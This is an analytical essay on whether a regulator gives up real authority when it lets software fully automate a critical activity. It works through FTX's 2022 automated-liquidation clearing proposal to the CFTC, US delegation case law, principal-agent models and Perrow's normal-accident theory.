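# Whether a regulator gives up authority when it lets software run a critical activity

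## The claim and the argument for it

Regulatory agencies license, inspect and discipline firms whose business can hurt outsiders, such as banks, airlines and nuclear plants. Much of this work is supervising people. An inspector can ask a trader or a plant operator what happened and why, and order that person to act differently next time. These people have long used software as a tool, but software can now also carry out some regulated activities from beginning to end, and firms have begun to ask agencies for permission to run them that way.

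Hilary Allen, a law professor at American University in Washington, discussed one such request in *How Regulators Should Supervise Software*, a short essay published online in The Regulatory Review on 1 August 2022. The crypto exchange FTX had asked the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US agency for derivatives markets, to let software do risk-management work that brokers normally do. Allen asked who would set minimum standards for the software, who would check that FTX met them, and who would verify that the code matched the proposal. She pointed out that the CFTC did not have many software engineers.

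Allen argued that, until government develops the expertise to supervise software, permission to fully automate a critical activity "will necessarily entail the regulatory agency abdicating some ..." over it. Even a small loss of authority would be consistent with "some", but "necessarily" makes the claim a bold one, because a single agency that allowed full automation without that expertise and lost no authority would refute it. The main question is therefore how much authority an agency loses, which Allen did not try to measure. She also did not say whether she meant the legal right to decide (formal authority) or effective control over what happens (real authority).

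Her claim also concerns authority, which is separate from safety. Software might do a job better than the people it replaced and still leave the agency with less say over how the job is done. In *Driverless Finance*, an earlier law review article, Allen (2020) granted that automated finance would probably perform well most of the time, perhaps better than humans.

### Four terms

In full automation, software both decides and acts, and no person approves the individual action. In some online investment services, for example, an algorithm picks a customer's portfolio and manages it without a human adviser. A human is in the loop when a person must approve an action, or can stop it before it takes effect. Other investment services keep a human in the loop, because their algorithms only supply information to an adviser, who then deals with the customer. A high-frequency trading program may hold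 an asset for a few milliseconds, so an engineer who can shut the program down after a run of bad orders was not in the loop for those orders.

A critical activity is a regulated activity whose failure can seriously harm people who did not choose the risk. One example is derivatives clearing, in which a clearinghouse stands between the two sides of a trade and collects collateral, known as margin, from both. Its collapse could spread losses to people who never traded there. Supervisory expertise is the ability to set standards for software, check that firms meet them, and verify that the software does what the firm says. An agency has this expertise if, for instance, its staff can run a trading program through a simulated crash and tell whether it stops where the firm promised.

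### The argument in steps

Allen wrote an opinion essay and did not set out formal premises, so the numbered version below is a reconstruction and the wording is not hers. Each premise comes with the kind of fact that would make it false.

1. An agency controls an activity only so far as it can set standards, tell whether firms meet them, and intervene when they do not. This would be false if an agency that could not tell good software from bad could still steer the results, for instance by making the firm pay for every loss.
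2. Under full automation the software settles what happens, and no person exercises discretion whom the agency can question or instruct. People at the firm who watched the software, and could change its behavior fast enough for an agency's order to matter, would be a counterexample.
3. Control over a fully automated activity therefore requires the ability to assess software. It would not, if the agency could learn all it needed from some other source, such as the record of results.
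4. The agency lacks this ability, and nobody else in government supplies it. An agency with capable engineers of its own, or on loan from another public body, would falsify this.

An agency that lets software run a critical activity therefore gives some control to whoever writes the software, until the government can assess that software.

The reconstruction helps explain why Allen wrote "some". An agency without software engineers cannot set sensible technical standards or check them, but it can still intervene. The CFTC could order a clearinghouse to stop trading even if nobody at the agency understood the clearinghouse's code. But it would have trouble knowing when to give the order, and might well learn of a fault only after the fault had caused damage.

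To illustrate the human discretion that software would remove, Allen used an example from the spring of 2020. A technical glitch reportedly kept the bank Citi from posting margin on time, and the clearinghouse, ICE, chose not to liquidate Citi's position. Software of the kind FTX proposed would have liquidated it at once. The episode is good evidence that people bend rules in useful ways, but weaker evidence about the authority of agencies, because the discretion belonged to ICE, a private company, and Allen did not report that the CFTC had any part in the decision. When software replaces such people, an agency loses somebody to call. That loss matters in a crisis, but it is smaller than "abdicating" suggests.

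Two years before the essay, Allen had argued that regulators need not read source code to assess software. Reading code is a poor way to predict what a program will do, and even expert programmers miss simple bugs in their own work. She quoted an estimate that a program of only 1,000 lines can contain more than a trillion trillion possible paths. Regulators could instead run the program in a test mode to see how it responds, and make its programmers explain which factors it uses.

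Testing of this sort makes the premise easier to satisfy, but the premise still matters, because somebody has to know which conditions to test and a firm can cheat. Allen (2024), in *Reinventing Operational Risk Regulation for a World of Climate Change*, recalled the case of Volkswagen, whose cars carried software that recognized official emissions tests and made the cars perform differently during them. Machine learning adds a further difficulty, because such programs derive their own rules from data and their programmers often cannot explain a particular result. This affects the conclusion as well as the premise. If the firm does not understand its program either, some of the control that the agency gives up passes to nobody.

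The remaining premise is that government lacks the expertise, an empirical claim that may stop being true after the next hiring round. Allen (2022) wrote in *Resurrecting the OFR* that financial regulators need new types of expertise to deal with systemic threats. In 2024 she found that computer science and data science were still poorly represented among banking regulators, and noted that government salaries rarely compete with private ones. Expertise may differ between agencies and countries, and a reader who doubts Allen's conclusion may find this the easiest premise to attack.

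### What Allen would have agencies do

Allen's simplest advice is that an agency should insist on a human in the loop where automation would make an activity only marginally more efficient. She thinks so small a gain does not justify the risk. The issue of abdication then does not arise, because the agency still has someone to question.

If the agency does want automation, Allen would hold critical software to the kind of standards that engineers use where failure can kill, such as aviation's DO-178. Developers who follow DO-178 must trace every requirement in the design document to the code that carries it out, and every line of code back to a requirement, so that no code remains whose purpose nobody knows. She would apply similar rules to financial infrastructure because, she argued, severe economic harm can turn into physical harm. Allen acknowledged that a standard does little for an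 agency that cannot tell whether a firm has met it, so she also wanted agencies to hire engineers, Congress to raise their budgets, or government to concentrate the expertise in a shared "hub" agency. One of her candidates for that role, the Treasury's Office of Financial Research, later faced drastic cuts, and Feldberg objected to them in *This is not the time to disable our financial early warning system*.

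Her last remedy is the backstop, a protection that works even if the software fails. Pilots can switch off the autopilot and fly the aircraft themselves, and Allen wanted financial regulators to have circuit breakers and other means to halt automated transactions. Backstops are in slight tension with her main claim, because an agency can demand one without understanding the software, so a good backstop preserves some control where expertise is missing. How much control it preserves depends on the activity. A trading halt doesn't help an investor whose position the software has already sold by mistake, and someone still has to decide what will trigger the halt.

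### Accidents that expertise does not prevent

Allen did not think that automated systems would be safe even once an agency had expertise. She wrote that complex software will always be vulnerable to "normal accidents", a term from the sociologist Charles Perrow. In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow (1999) argued that adding warnings and safeguards, the usual engineering response to danger, cannot succeed in certain systems because their complexity makes failures inevitable.

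Interactive complexity and tight coupling make a system prone to such accidents. In an interactively complex system, small failures combine in ways that the designers never planned and the operators cannot understand in time to act. In a tightly coupled system, events follow one another fast and in a fixed order, there is little slack, and nobody can isolate the part that has failed. Its operators depend largely on the safety devices the designers thought to include, whereas operators of a loosely coupled system can often improvise a way out.

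Perrow's book illustrates the idea with a tanker on the Mississippi, the *Dauntless Colocotronis*, which grazed a sunken wreck that some charts showed in the wrong place. The gash happened to open where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat, and leaked past the packing around a shaft into the engine room, where it evaporated and exploded. The crew sprayed the fire with water, which spread the oil. The connection between the bottom of the hull and the engine room was not part of the ship's design, and nobody aboard could see it forming.

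Perrow called an accident "normal" when the system itself makes it possible, so that replacing a careless operator or a faulty valve will not remove the possibility. The word does not mean frequent. As Perrow put it, "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once." A system's character can change, and Perrow thought that better organization and technology had reduced both complexity and coupling in air traffic control.

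The theory plausibly applies to software. Allen drew on a thesis by the computer scientist Barbara Chamberlin, who studied published reports of technical breakdowns to see how one failure led to another. In one case, a fault left customers' balances at zero and the database unable to accept new entries. The billing system then charged customers' credit cards repeatedly because it could not record that a charge had gone through. A competent inspector might have examined either component without foreseeing what the two would do together. Testers cannot try every path through a large program, and engineers writing an emergency repair may have no time for the usual tests.

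It is less certain that the theory also fits finance as a whole, and Perrow himself resisted one attempt to apply it there. In *The meltdown was not an accident* (2010), he conceded that the financial system before 2008 was complex and tightly coupled, but blamed the crisis on people who knew the risks they were imposing on others. In *A normal accident analysis of the mortgage meltdown*, Palmer and Maher (2010) gave more weight to the structure of the system and called for less complexity and looser coupling, though they accepted that wrongdoing played a part. If Perrow was right about 2008, regulators then needed the will to restrain people more than they needed a better understanding of complex systems.

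Another school, high-reliability theory, holds that well-run organizations can operate dangerous technology with very few accidents. AHRQ (2019), the US government's agency for research on health care quality, describes Perrow's view as the more pessimistic of the two. If high-reliability theory is right, expert supervision can achieve more than Allen allowed.

Perrow's theory also complicates Allen's advice on backstops, which included redundancies. Perrow cited E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, who thought redundant components had become a main source of failure in reactors as well as the main defense against it, because each addition made the design more complex. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. On this account, a second automated system that monitors the first may cause new accidents. Frictions and trading halts look safer because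 they slow events down, which loosens the coupling.

### The essay in Allen's wider work

Allen already had a settled view of automated finance when she took up the FTX application. In a 2020 article, she argued that algorithms make the financial system more fragile by adding complexity and speed and by leading many firms to act alike. She called for precautionary regulation, which does not wait for proof of harm, and said openly that she did not intend an even-handed account of costs and benefits. She also anticipated her later claim by warning about what would follow if regulators were to "wave the white flag" over algorithms too complex for them to supervise. In a book with the same title, *Driverless Finance*, she added a proposal to license new financial technologies. In May 2022, Allen and two co-authors urged the CFTC to reject FTX's request in *Non-Intermediate Clearing of Crypto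 Derivatives on Margin is a Bad Idea* (2022). She later turned to the technology that regulators build for themselves, arguing in *Regulatory Innovation and Permission to Fail* (2023) that agencies will need some public tolerance for failed experiments if they are to keep up with the industries they oversee. Most of this work concerns finance, but she addressed the closing advice in her August 2022 essay to any regulator that must decide how to supervise an automated system.

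## What it means for an agency to give up authority

An agency can lose the legal power to decide, for instance when Congress repeals the statute that grants it. It can keep the power but never use it, like an inspectorate that stops inspecting. Or it can keep the power and want to use it, but not know enough to tell when it should. People might describe any of these as giving up authority, but each calls for a different remedy.

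Allen's complaint in The Regulatory Review was that CFTC officials lacked the knowledge to check FTX's software. The agency would have kept its legal powers over FTX after approving the application, and Allen did not suggest that officials would be reluctant to use them. Her remedy of hiring engineers also suggests that she saw the problem as a lack of knowledge, because hiring them would not restore a lost legal power.

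An agency delegates when it lets another party act but keeps the means to check and overrule that party. If it doesn't keep those means, it abdicates. The word is slightly odd here, since a king who abdicates also gives up his title, while an agency could abdicate in this sense and still have every legal power it started with, if it no longer had any way of knowing when to use them.

### What US courts forbid

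American courts stop agencies from handing over some decisions, and the leading case is about telephones. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 empowered the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to make established local phone companies share parts of their networks with new rivals, and required it to consider whether a rival would be "impaired" without access. In 2003 the FCC found that rivals across the country were impaired without access to the switches that served homes and small businesses, but it allowed state commissions to decide otherwise for particular markets. The states had almost unlimited discretion to define those markets. A company that disliked a state's decision could ask the FCC for a ruling, but had no assurance that the FCC would ever respond.

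The D.C. Circuit rejected this arrangement in *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2004). It held that an agency may normally delegate decisions to its own subordinates, because the agency remains responsible for them. The agency may not delegate them to an outside body, public or private, without affirmative evidence that Congress authorized it to. The judges worried that delegating to outsiders makes it unclear who is accountable, and that outsiders may pursue their own goals. Earlier rulings had conflicted. The Harvard law professor Matthew Stephenson, who was a law clerk at the time, recalled the case law as "a confusing mess" in *When and Why Agencies Must Decide for Themselves* (2023), and credited the opinion with putting it in order.

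The court allowed agencies to involve outsiders in three ways. An agency may make its own approval depend on an outsider's, if the connection is reasonable. For example, the managers of a national seashore could require drivers to hold a permit from the neighboring town. An agency may also have outsiders gather facts, as one federal agency did when it hired a contractor to survey residential treatment centers but kept the final say on certifying them. Finally, an agency may take outside advice, provided it makes the final decision and doesn't merely "rubber-stamp" the adviser's proposals.

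Permitting a firm to use software would usually not break these rules. The FCC gave away a determination that Congress had assigned to it, whereas Congress did not assign individual margin calls to the CFTC. Brokers and clearinghouses were already making them under the CFTC's supervision, so replacing the broker with a program moves the decision from one private party to another. The conclusion might change if a statute required the agency itself to determine something and the agency accepted the software's output as final. If an agency had to certify each week that a clearinghouse held enough collateral, and it simply signed whatever figure the clearinghouse's own program produced, the arrangement would look much like the FCC's scheme. The agency would no doubt argue that it was using the program to gather facts.

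The rule about private bodies also has a constitutional version, the private nondelegation doctrine. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a statute that let certain coal producers set hours and wages for the rest of their industry. Four years later, it approved a scheme in which boards of coal companies only proposed minimum prices, which an agency could accept, reject or change. A firm that automates its own business differs from the coal producers of 1936 because its software does not write rules that bind its competitors.

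The most recent major decision on the subject, the U.S. Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), concerned a private nonprofit company that helps the FCC run a fund that subsidizes telephone and internet service. Each quarter the company estimates what the subsidies will cost and adds up the revenues that phone carriers expect. The FCC reviews the figures and uses them to set the share of revenue that carriers must pay into the fund, which was 25.2 percent in early 2022. The Court found the company clearly subordinate to the FCC, which appoints its board, approves its budget and will consider any of its decisions afresh if somebody complains.

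The challengers objected that the FCC's approval was too often automatic. The Court answered that the frequency of changes did not matter legally, because the company's figures could not take effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given". It also offered innocent explanations for the lack of changes. The company and the FCC may have settled their differences in private beforehand, or the company's job may have been too narrow to cause many disputes. Even so, the constitutional test does not address Allen's concern, since an agency that approved every proposal because it couldn't tell the good ones from the bad would still be the body whose approval counted.

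It is unclear how this fits with the D.C. Circuit's warning against rubber-stamping, though the D.C. Circuit was deciding the limits of an agency's statutory powers and the later court was applying the Constitution. The constitutional doctrine may have a limited future. Justice Jackson doubted in a separate opinion whether it was viable at all, as the law firm Venable (2025) pointed out.

The U.S. Supreme Court used the word "abdication" in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). Prisoners facing execution by lethal injection had asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to act against the use of drugs it had never approved for that purpose. The FDA refused, and the Court held that judges should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. In a footnote, the Court left open whether judges could review the decision if an agency has "consciously and expressly adopted a general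 policy" so extreme that it amounts to abdicating its statutory responsibilities. The Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review of Actions Legally Committed to an Agency's Discretion*, a guide for legislators, describes such a policy only as one that "might possibly" overcome the presumption.

An agency without software engineers fits this exception badly, because it fails to find violations rather than deciding to ignore them. The Court also listed a shortage of resources among the factors an agency may weigh when it declines to act, so the staffing problem that troubled Allen would probably help the agency in court.

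A challenger would do better to rely on the distinction the Court drew in the same case between refusals to enforce and affirmative approvals. Judges could review a Transportation Secretary's approval of a highway through a park in Memphis, for example, because the statute set clear guidelines. Permission to automate is also an approval, so where a statute supplies standards, somebody could ask a court to set the permission aside as arbitrary, perhaps because the agency never looked at whether the software worked. But that lawsuit would challenge the agency's reasoning, and the judges would probably know no more about software than the agency did. Even without engineers, an agency with good lawyers might well write an explanation that satisfied them.

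### Formal and real authority

In these cases the courts mostly protected formal authority, the legal right to decide, whereas Allen was concerned with real authority, or effective control. The terms come from economics, where *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) uses a model to explain why someone can have formal authority without real authority, as when shareholders have limited control over their own company's board.

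In the model, a principal and an agent have to choose one project from several, or none. The principal has the right to decide. At the start, all the projects look alike to both of them. The principal's best project would bring her a profit of B, and the agent's best project, which may or may not be the same one, would bring him a private benefit of b. Some projects are so bad that neither party would choose a project without knowing more. Each can put effort into learning about the projects. The principal learns everything about them with probability E and otherwise learns nothing, and the agent does the same with probability e. He then makes a recommendation, and she decides.

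A principal who has learned about the projects picks her favorite, whatever the agent recommends. If she has learned nothing and he has, he recommends his own favorite and she accepts it, because on average it is better for her than no project, and a project she picked herself might be terrible. If neither has learned anything, they do nothing. The agent therefore effectively decides with probability

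(1 − E) × e

Here the regulator is the principal and the firm is the agent. In a hypothetical case, the regulator understands a software proposal 5 percent of the time (E = 0.05) and the firm understands it 90 percent of the time (e = 0.9). Then (1 − 0.05) × 0.9 = 0.855, so the firm effectively decides in about 86 cases out of 100. The regulator decides in 5, and in the rest nothing goes ahead. If the regulator hires enough engineers to raise E to 0.5, the firm's share falls to 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The regulator's real authority is then ten times larger, although its legal powers are the same.

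How much a loss of real authority matters depends on how far the firm and the regulator want the same thing. Before the cost of learning, the principal's expected profit in the model is

E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

where α, a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction of B that she can expect from the agent's favorite project. Keep E at 0.05 and e at 0.9. If α is 0.9, because the firm wants nearly what the regulator wants, the regulator gets about 82 percent of the best possible result. If α is 0.3, it gets about 31 percent. The firm decides equally often in both cases. So Allen's claim could be true of a conscientious firm as well as a reckless one, but the loss of authority would matter much more with the reckless one.

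The firm's knowledge may also depend on the regulator's. Aghion and Tirole showed that an agent who expects the principal to overrule him puts less effort into learning, so a well-informed principal keeps control but loses some of the agent's initiative. They contrasted this with ordinary monitoring, such as a tax audit, where both sides know beforehand what counts as cheating and closer checks improve behavior. Checking software against a written standard looks more like the tax audit. A firm that cites lost initiative to argue against close supervision therefore has a weak case against engineers who check its compliance, and a better one against engineers who want to redesign its product.

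In another respect, the model understates how much control can be lost through automation. In the model, an agent who has learned nothing proposes nothing, but a firm can use a machine-learning system without understanding it. Some of the 9.5 percent of cases in the example above in which neither side knew anything would then go ahead with nobody in control. The model also treats lack of time, along with having too many agents to watch, as a reason principals accept whatever their agents propose. Software that acts in milliseconds leaves an official no time to consider each action.

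### The power to refuse

In this model, a principal who knows nothing loses all control because Aghion and Tirole assume, in a footnote, that she would rather accept a project that suits the agent than have no project. That is reasonable for a manager who needs something done, but less so for a regulator, who often has a tolerable alternative, such as leaving the human brokers where they are, and who may be risking a disaster.

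Suppose a regulator believes a piece of software has a 95 percent chance of bringing a benefit worth 1 and a 5 percent chance of doing harm worth 50. The expected value of approval is 0.95 − 2.5 = −1.55, so a regulator that knows nothing more should refuse. By refusing, it keeps control of the decision even though it doesn't know which outcome the software would produce.

A regulator can also get information from a firm by refusing approval. In the footnote's example, one of the available projects would hurt the principal, and the agent has evidence that she can verify. She can refuse to approve anything until he shows that his proposal is not the harmful one. Regulators do this whenever they put the burden of proof on the applicant. For example, a company must show the FDA that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it in the United States.

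But this only works if the regulator can verify the evidence. Economists call information "hard" if the recipient can check it and "soft" if the recipient has to take it on trust. A test report on a trading program may be hard information for an engineer but soft information for a lawyer, who can't tell whether the tests covered the conditions that matter. An agency full of lawyers can still decide whether to allow any automation, but it will have trouble deciding which systems to allow. If it always refuses, it gives up no authority, but the public goes without good software. If it starts to approve proposals on evidence it can't judge, the firm is effectively deciding again. Allen's sentence was about agencies that allow full automation, so the power to refuse doesn't refute it. It does show that an agency that doesn't understand the software loses more authority if it also approves it.

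An agency can also let an activity go ahead and keep the right to stop it later. Aghion and Tirole called this contingent delegation: the agent acts without prior approval, and the principal can stop him later at some loss to herself. If stopping him would mean a loss of 10, she will accept a loss of 4 from his action but step in to prevent a loss of 30. The power to suspend a permit works this way. It gives a regulator less control than prior approval, and it gives more than full delegation only if the regulator finds out about the loss.

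### Control without expertise

Political scientists have argued for decades about a similar problem, in which Congress is the principal and the agencies are agents that know more than it does. According to *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994), some scholars assumed that bureaucrats would use their expertise to mislead legislators and concluded that delegation was equivalent to abdication, while others trusted legislative oversight.

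Kiewiet and McCubbins, in *The Logic of Delegation* (1991), rejected the conventional view that delegation inevitably ends in abdication. They argued that a principal can control an agent by screening candidates, writing terms that give the agent a reason to behave, requiring reports, and punishing failure. McCubbins's essay *Abdication or Delegation?* treated the problem as one with a political solution rather than a constitutional one. These arguments are a serious objection to Allen. Most members of Congress are not chemists or engineers, yet they have some control over agencies full of them. Perhaps the CFTC could control a clearinghouse's software in the same way.

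Legislators manage this partly because they leave much of the monitoring to others. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished "police patrols" from "fire alarms". In a police patrol, the overseer looks for problems itself. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give reading documents, commissioning scientific studies and holding hearings as examples, and describe the method as costly. With fire alarms, the overseer sets up a system for citizens and interest groups to monitor and report what they find. A regulator can set up a similar system for a firm's customers, employees and competitors.

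An agency that relies on complaints, or "fire alarms," needs little expertise when victims notice the harm, can connect it to the firm, and complain while somebody can still put it right. If a brokerage's program charges a customer twice, she will see it on her statement and can complain. The agency doesn't need to know anything about code to order a refund and tell the firm to fix the fault.

Complaints work badly when harm is hidden, sudden or irreversible. A program that gives every customer a slightly worse price than the best one available may cost them a great deal in total without any of them noticing. A program can also sell thousands of positions before the first customer can complain. If a patient dies or a clearinghouse collapses, a complaint may help protect others, but it can't undo the harm already done.

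The risk of rare disasters is even harder to judge, because a lack of complaints is weak evidence of safety. Suppose an automated system has a 5 percent chance each year of failing catastrophically and otherwise works perfectly. Its chance of going ten years without a failure is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent. An agency that relied on complaints would probably receive none in that decade, and might conclude that a very dangerous system was safe.

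Someone also has to judge the complaints that do arrive. A customer whose position the software has sold will often say the sale was a mistake, and a competitor has its own reasons for complaining. If the dispute is about what the program should have done under unusual conditions, an agency without engineers may have to ask the firm under suspicion.

Threats of punishment share some of these limits. A large fine gives a firm a reason to test its software carefully even if the agency can't. But a company can lose no more than it has, so a fine does little to deter it from taking a risk that would bankrupt it anyway. A fine also won't help much if the firm doesn't understand the software either, because it may not know what to change.

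Courts use another substitute for expertise. Caputo (2025) observed in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* that judges often cannot tell whether an agency's technical decision was right, but can still check whether the agency gave its real reasons and considered all the evidence. Caputo suggested similar requirements for AI systems that make decisions about AI governance. A regulator could similarly require a firm to keep records of why its software acted and which tests the firm ran before each change.

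Requirements like these would give a regulator more control, though probably less than courts have over agencies. A court usually hears from an opponent who has searched the agency's record for mistakes. There may be nobody doing this for a private firm's records. A firm can also complete every step on a checklist but do some of them badly, which is hard to notice without knowing what a good test looks like.

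The objection from political science therefore holds for some activities. An agency without software engineers could allow full automation and keep most of its control if mistakes are visible, small and reversible, so Allen's "necessarily" looks too strong unless "some" covers very small losses. Her claim is close to right when harm is hidden, sudden or irreversible, because the substitutes for expertise are then much weaker. Critical activities tend to be of this kind, and she limited her claim to them.

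### When the agency automates its own decisions

So far the firm has automated its work and the agency has supervised it. An agency can also automate its own work, for example by letting a program decide who qualifies for a disability benefit. In *The Automated Administrative State* (2021), Ryan Calo and Danielle Keats Citron criticized this practice. They argued that legislators give agencies so much power because agencies are expert and can respond to changing conditions, and that an agency loses the qualities that justified its power when it hands its decisions to software. Caputo lists their article among broader analyses of whether machine learning weakens the accountability and legitimacy of government.

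The legal position is different here because Congress did assign these decisions to the agency. It is unclear whether a program bought from a contractor is more like a subordinate official, who may decide, or an outside adviser, who may not. An agency could try to avoid the issue by having an employee approve each result. But if the employee approves everything, the agency keeps formal authority while giving up most of the real authority. The U.S. Supreme Court's reasoning in 2025 suggests that judges may accept this.

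The two cases also differ in what knowledge the agency lacks. In Allen's case, the agency never had the expertise because the software is new, but it could hire engineers. In the case that worried Calo and Citron, the agency may have known a great deal about disability and may lose that knowledge as experienced staff leave without being replaced, and hiring engineers would not restore it. Caputo was more hopeful and thought AI might eventually allow better government than people can manage alone, though perhaps with an accountable person still making the final decision on important matters.

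An agency could easily end up with both problems. If the CFTC had bought a program to monitor FTX's, and the two had given different results on whether a customer owed more margin, somebody at the CFTC would still have had to work out which was wrong.

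## Retail derivatives: FTX's plan to replace brokers with software

In a futures contract, one party agrees to buy something at a fixed price on a later date, and the other agrees to sell it. A clearinghouse between them makes sure the winning party is paid even if the losing party can't pay.

A customer posts initial margin to open a position and must then keep the account above a lower level called maintenance margin. With most contracts, the clearinghouse holds only part of what the customer could lose. If it holds the full amount, the contract is fully collateralized, and a customer who can't pay poses no risk to the clearinghouse.

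Most American customers reach a clearinghouse through a broker, legally known as a futures commission merchant. The broker collects margin from its customers and guarantees their debts to the clearinghouse. Its own capital is at risk if a customer defaults, so it has a reason to find out who its customers are and what they can afford. Its employees can also call a customer and agree to wait until the afternoon for a payment.

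FTX's American derivatives business, LedgerX, already cleared contracts without brokers, but only fully collateralized ones. In February 2022 it asked the CFTC for permission to offer margined contracts to the public without brokers too. It made its legal case in *Permissibility and Benefits of Direct Clearing Model under the Commodity Exchange Act* (FTX US Derivatives, 2022), a letter to the head of the agency's clearing division.

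### What the software would do

Under FTX's plan, every customer would become a direct member of the clearinghouse and deposit collateral before trading. Software would compare each account with its maintenance margin around the clock, including weekends. If an account fell short, the software would start selling without asking the customer for more money.

Accounts differ on how often the software would check margin. FTX's letter promised a check "approximately once per second", while the CFTC's *Request for Comment on FTX Request for Amended DCO Registration Order* gave the interval as 30 seconds. (DCO, for derivatives clearing organization, is the legal name for a clearinghouse.) About once a second is the better figure because the letter is FTX's own statement of its plan. But FTX did not commit itself very firmly, since FTX US Derivatives' *DCO Exhibit G*, the part of the application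 that dealt with defaults, left the frequency of the automated steps to the company's Chief Risk Officer.

According to the exhibit, the software would first cancel the customer's pending orders and block new ones. It would then offer 10 percent of the position for sale about every six seconds on the exchange's ordinary order book, where anyone could buy it, until the account was back above the maintenance level. FTX expected to close a small position completely in about a minute if necessary.

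If the account kept falling and reached a second, lower threshold, the software would transfer the whole position to a backstop liquidity provider, a professional trader who had agreed beforehand to take over a certain volume of failing positions each minute and each hour. If these providers ran out of capacity, the software would assign what was left to customers who held large positions on the opposite side, starting with the ten largest. In its letter, FTX wrote that such customers "will be able to serve" as secondary providers, which sounds more voluntary than the description in the exhibit.

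The next backstop after the providers was a guaranty fund of $250 million of FTX's own cash, which would cover any account that fell below zero. If the fund ran out, the software would take the remaining losses from customers whose positions were in profit. FTX planned for its managers to consult one another and, "as appropriate", regulators only at the last step, when the clearinghouse itself was bankrupt and had to cancel contracts.

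The plan would have fully automated a critical activity, although people would still have chosen the settings. The Chief Risk Officer ran the default procedures, and the board and its risk committee had to approve significant changes. FTX had no committee to manage defaults as they happened, and explained that the process was too automated to need one.

### A worked example

Suppose a customer buys one contract worth $40,000. FTX used an initial margin of 20 percent and a maintenance margin of 15 percent in its own illustration, so the customer posts $8,000. If the contract's price falls to P, the customer has lost 40,000 − P, and the account is worth

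8,000 − (40,000 − P) = P − 32,000

FTX measured maintenance margin against the current market value of the position, so selling starts when

P − 32,000 < 0.15 × P

which happens when P drops below about $37,647, a fall of 5.9 percent. If FTX had used the original value instead, the customer would have needed a constant $6,000 and selling would have started at $38,000, after a fall of 5 percent.

At a price of $37,647, the account is worth $5,647. The software sells a tenth of the position, which leaves nine tenths of a contract, worth $33,882. The account now equals 16.7 percent of the position, so selling stops. It resumes if the price falls roughly another 2 percent, to about $36,900.

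The account reaches zero at $32,000, which is 15 percent below the price at which selling began, so FTX's plan depended on finding buyers before the price fell that far. A minute is plenty of time to find them in calm conditions, but it may not be in a crash.

Suppose the second threshold is 6 percent and the price drops to $34,000 so quickly that nobody buys any of the position. The account is then worth $2,000, or 5.9 percent of the contract's value, so a backstop provider would have taken over the contract at $32,000, the price at which the account is worth nothing. This would have given the provider the customer's last $2,000 as payment for taking the risk.

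FTX illustrated its plan with a milder scenario, in which a customer called Alice buys the equivalent of two bitcoins at $60,000 each and deposits $30,000, more than required. The price falls for 22 hours while the system sends her alerts. When the price drops below about $52,940, the software sells a tenth of her position within six seconds at the market price, and FTX loses nothing. The arithmetic is right, but Alice is the only customer in trouble and a buyer is available.

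### What people did for Citi

Allen contrasted FTX's plan with the leniency that Ice showed Citi over a late margin payment in the spring of 2020. The fullest account is a Financial Times report, which The Irish Times ran as *Citigroup tech glitch revealed during markets stress in March 2020* (2022). The payment fell due during the coronavirus market panic, and Ice's staff could see that the problem was only technical. Chris Edmonds, an Ice executive, told a CFTC roundtable in May 2022, "I had the keys to the castle", and said that declaring a default would have been "cataclysmic". He did not name Citi, but several people familiar with the matter did.

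Two people also told the newspaper that Ice had notified the CFTC of its plan to wait, which makes the episode more relevant to the agency's authority than Allen's account suggests. Ice made the decision, but CFTC officials knew about it while they could presumably still have objected. FTX's software would have sold the first tenth of the position within seconds, and officials would have learned of the sale afterwards.

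Supporters of FTX replied that its customers would post their collateral in advance, so nobody would be waiting for a payment like Citi's. That is a fair answer to the Citi case, but a customer whose account is falling may still want to add money, and technology can fail then too. Allen, Reiners and Clements (2022), in *LedgerX LLC d/b/a FTX US Derivatives (“FTX”) Request to Amend DCO Order*, a letter to the CFTC, described a Canadian customer of the exchange Binance. During the crash of May 2021, he tried for an hour to close a position while the app was not responding, and watched the system liquidate holdings that had been worth more than $10 million. The three law professors pointed out that he would have lost just as much if the app had worked and he had been asleep.

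Discretion also has drawbacks. Ice was right about Citi, but giving a failing bank more time may only let the losses grow. A clearinghouse may also be more patient with a large bank than with a small trader, whereas an automatic rule treats both alike.

### The case for the plan

FTX's best argument was speed. Traditional brokers usually collect margin once a day, so a customer can build up a day's losses before anyone asks for money, and crypto markets also move at weekends. In the exhibit, FTX contrasted its system with ones based on credit, where losses can build up for much longer and someone has to intervene manually. FTX weakened the point by comparing its checks with "traditional weekly margin calculations", because the weekly duty it went on to cite requires a broker to evaluate its own ability to meet margin requirements. Daily margin collection is a fairer comparison, and checking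 margin every second would still be a very large improvement on it.

FTX also argued that collateral is better evidence than credit checks. A broker may rely on a customer's stated income, occupation and credit score, any of which may be out of date. FTX would have looked only at money it already held, and customers could not have lost more than they deposited. Finally, it claimed to be opening futures markets to people brokers did not serve.

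The argument about collateral is sound as long as the software can sell in time. If it can't, FTX takes a loss and doesn't know who might be able to pay it.

### The case against it

CME Group, which owns the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, filed the longest objection, *Request for Comment on FTX Request for Amended DCO Registration Order* (2022). CME runs a large clearinghouse that depends on brokers, so it stood to lose business if FTX succeeded, but several of its points are good.

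CME's main worry was that automatic sales would trigger more automatic sales. In the worked example, a second round of selling begins after a further fall of 2 percent. If thousands of accounts sell at once, their orders may push the price down by that much and force sales in accounts that had been safe. CME gave several examples from crypto markets. In June 2017, one multimillion-dollar sale on the exchange GDAX set off margin account liquidations and about 800 automatic sell orders, and the price of ether fell from about $319 to 10 cents.

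Traders can also exploit a predictable seller. If they know the software will sell 10 percent every six seconds, they can sell first and buy back at a lower price, or push the price down at three in the morning to trigger the sales. Slower or less regular sales would be harder to exploit but would give up some of the speed that was FTX's main selling point.

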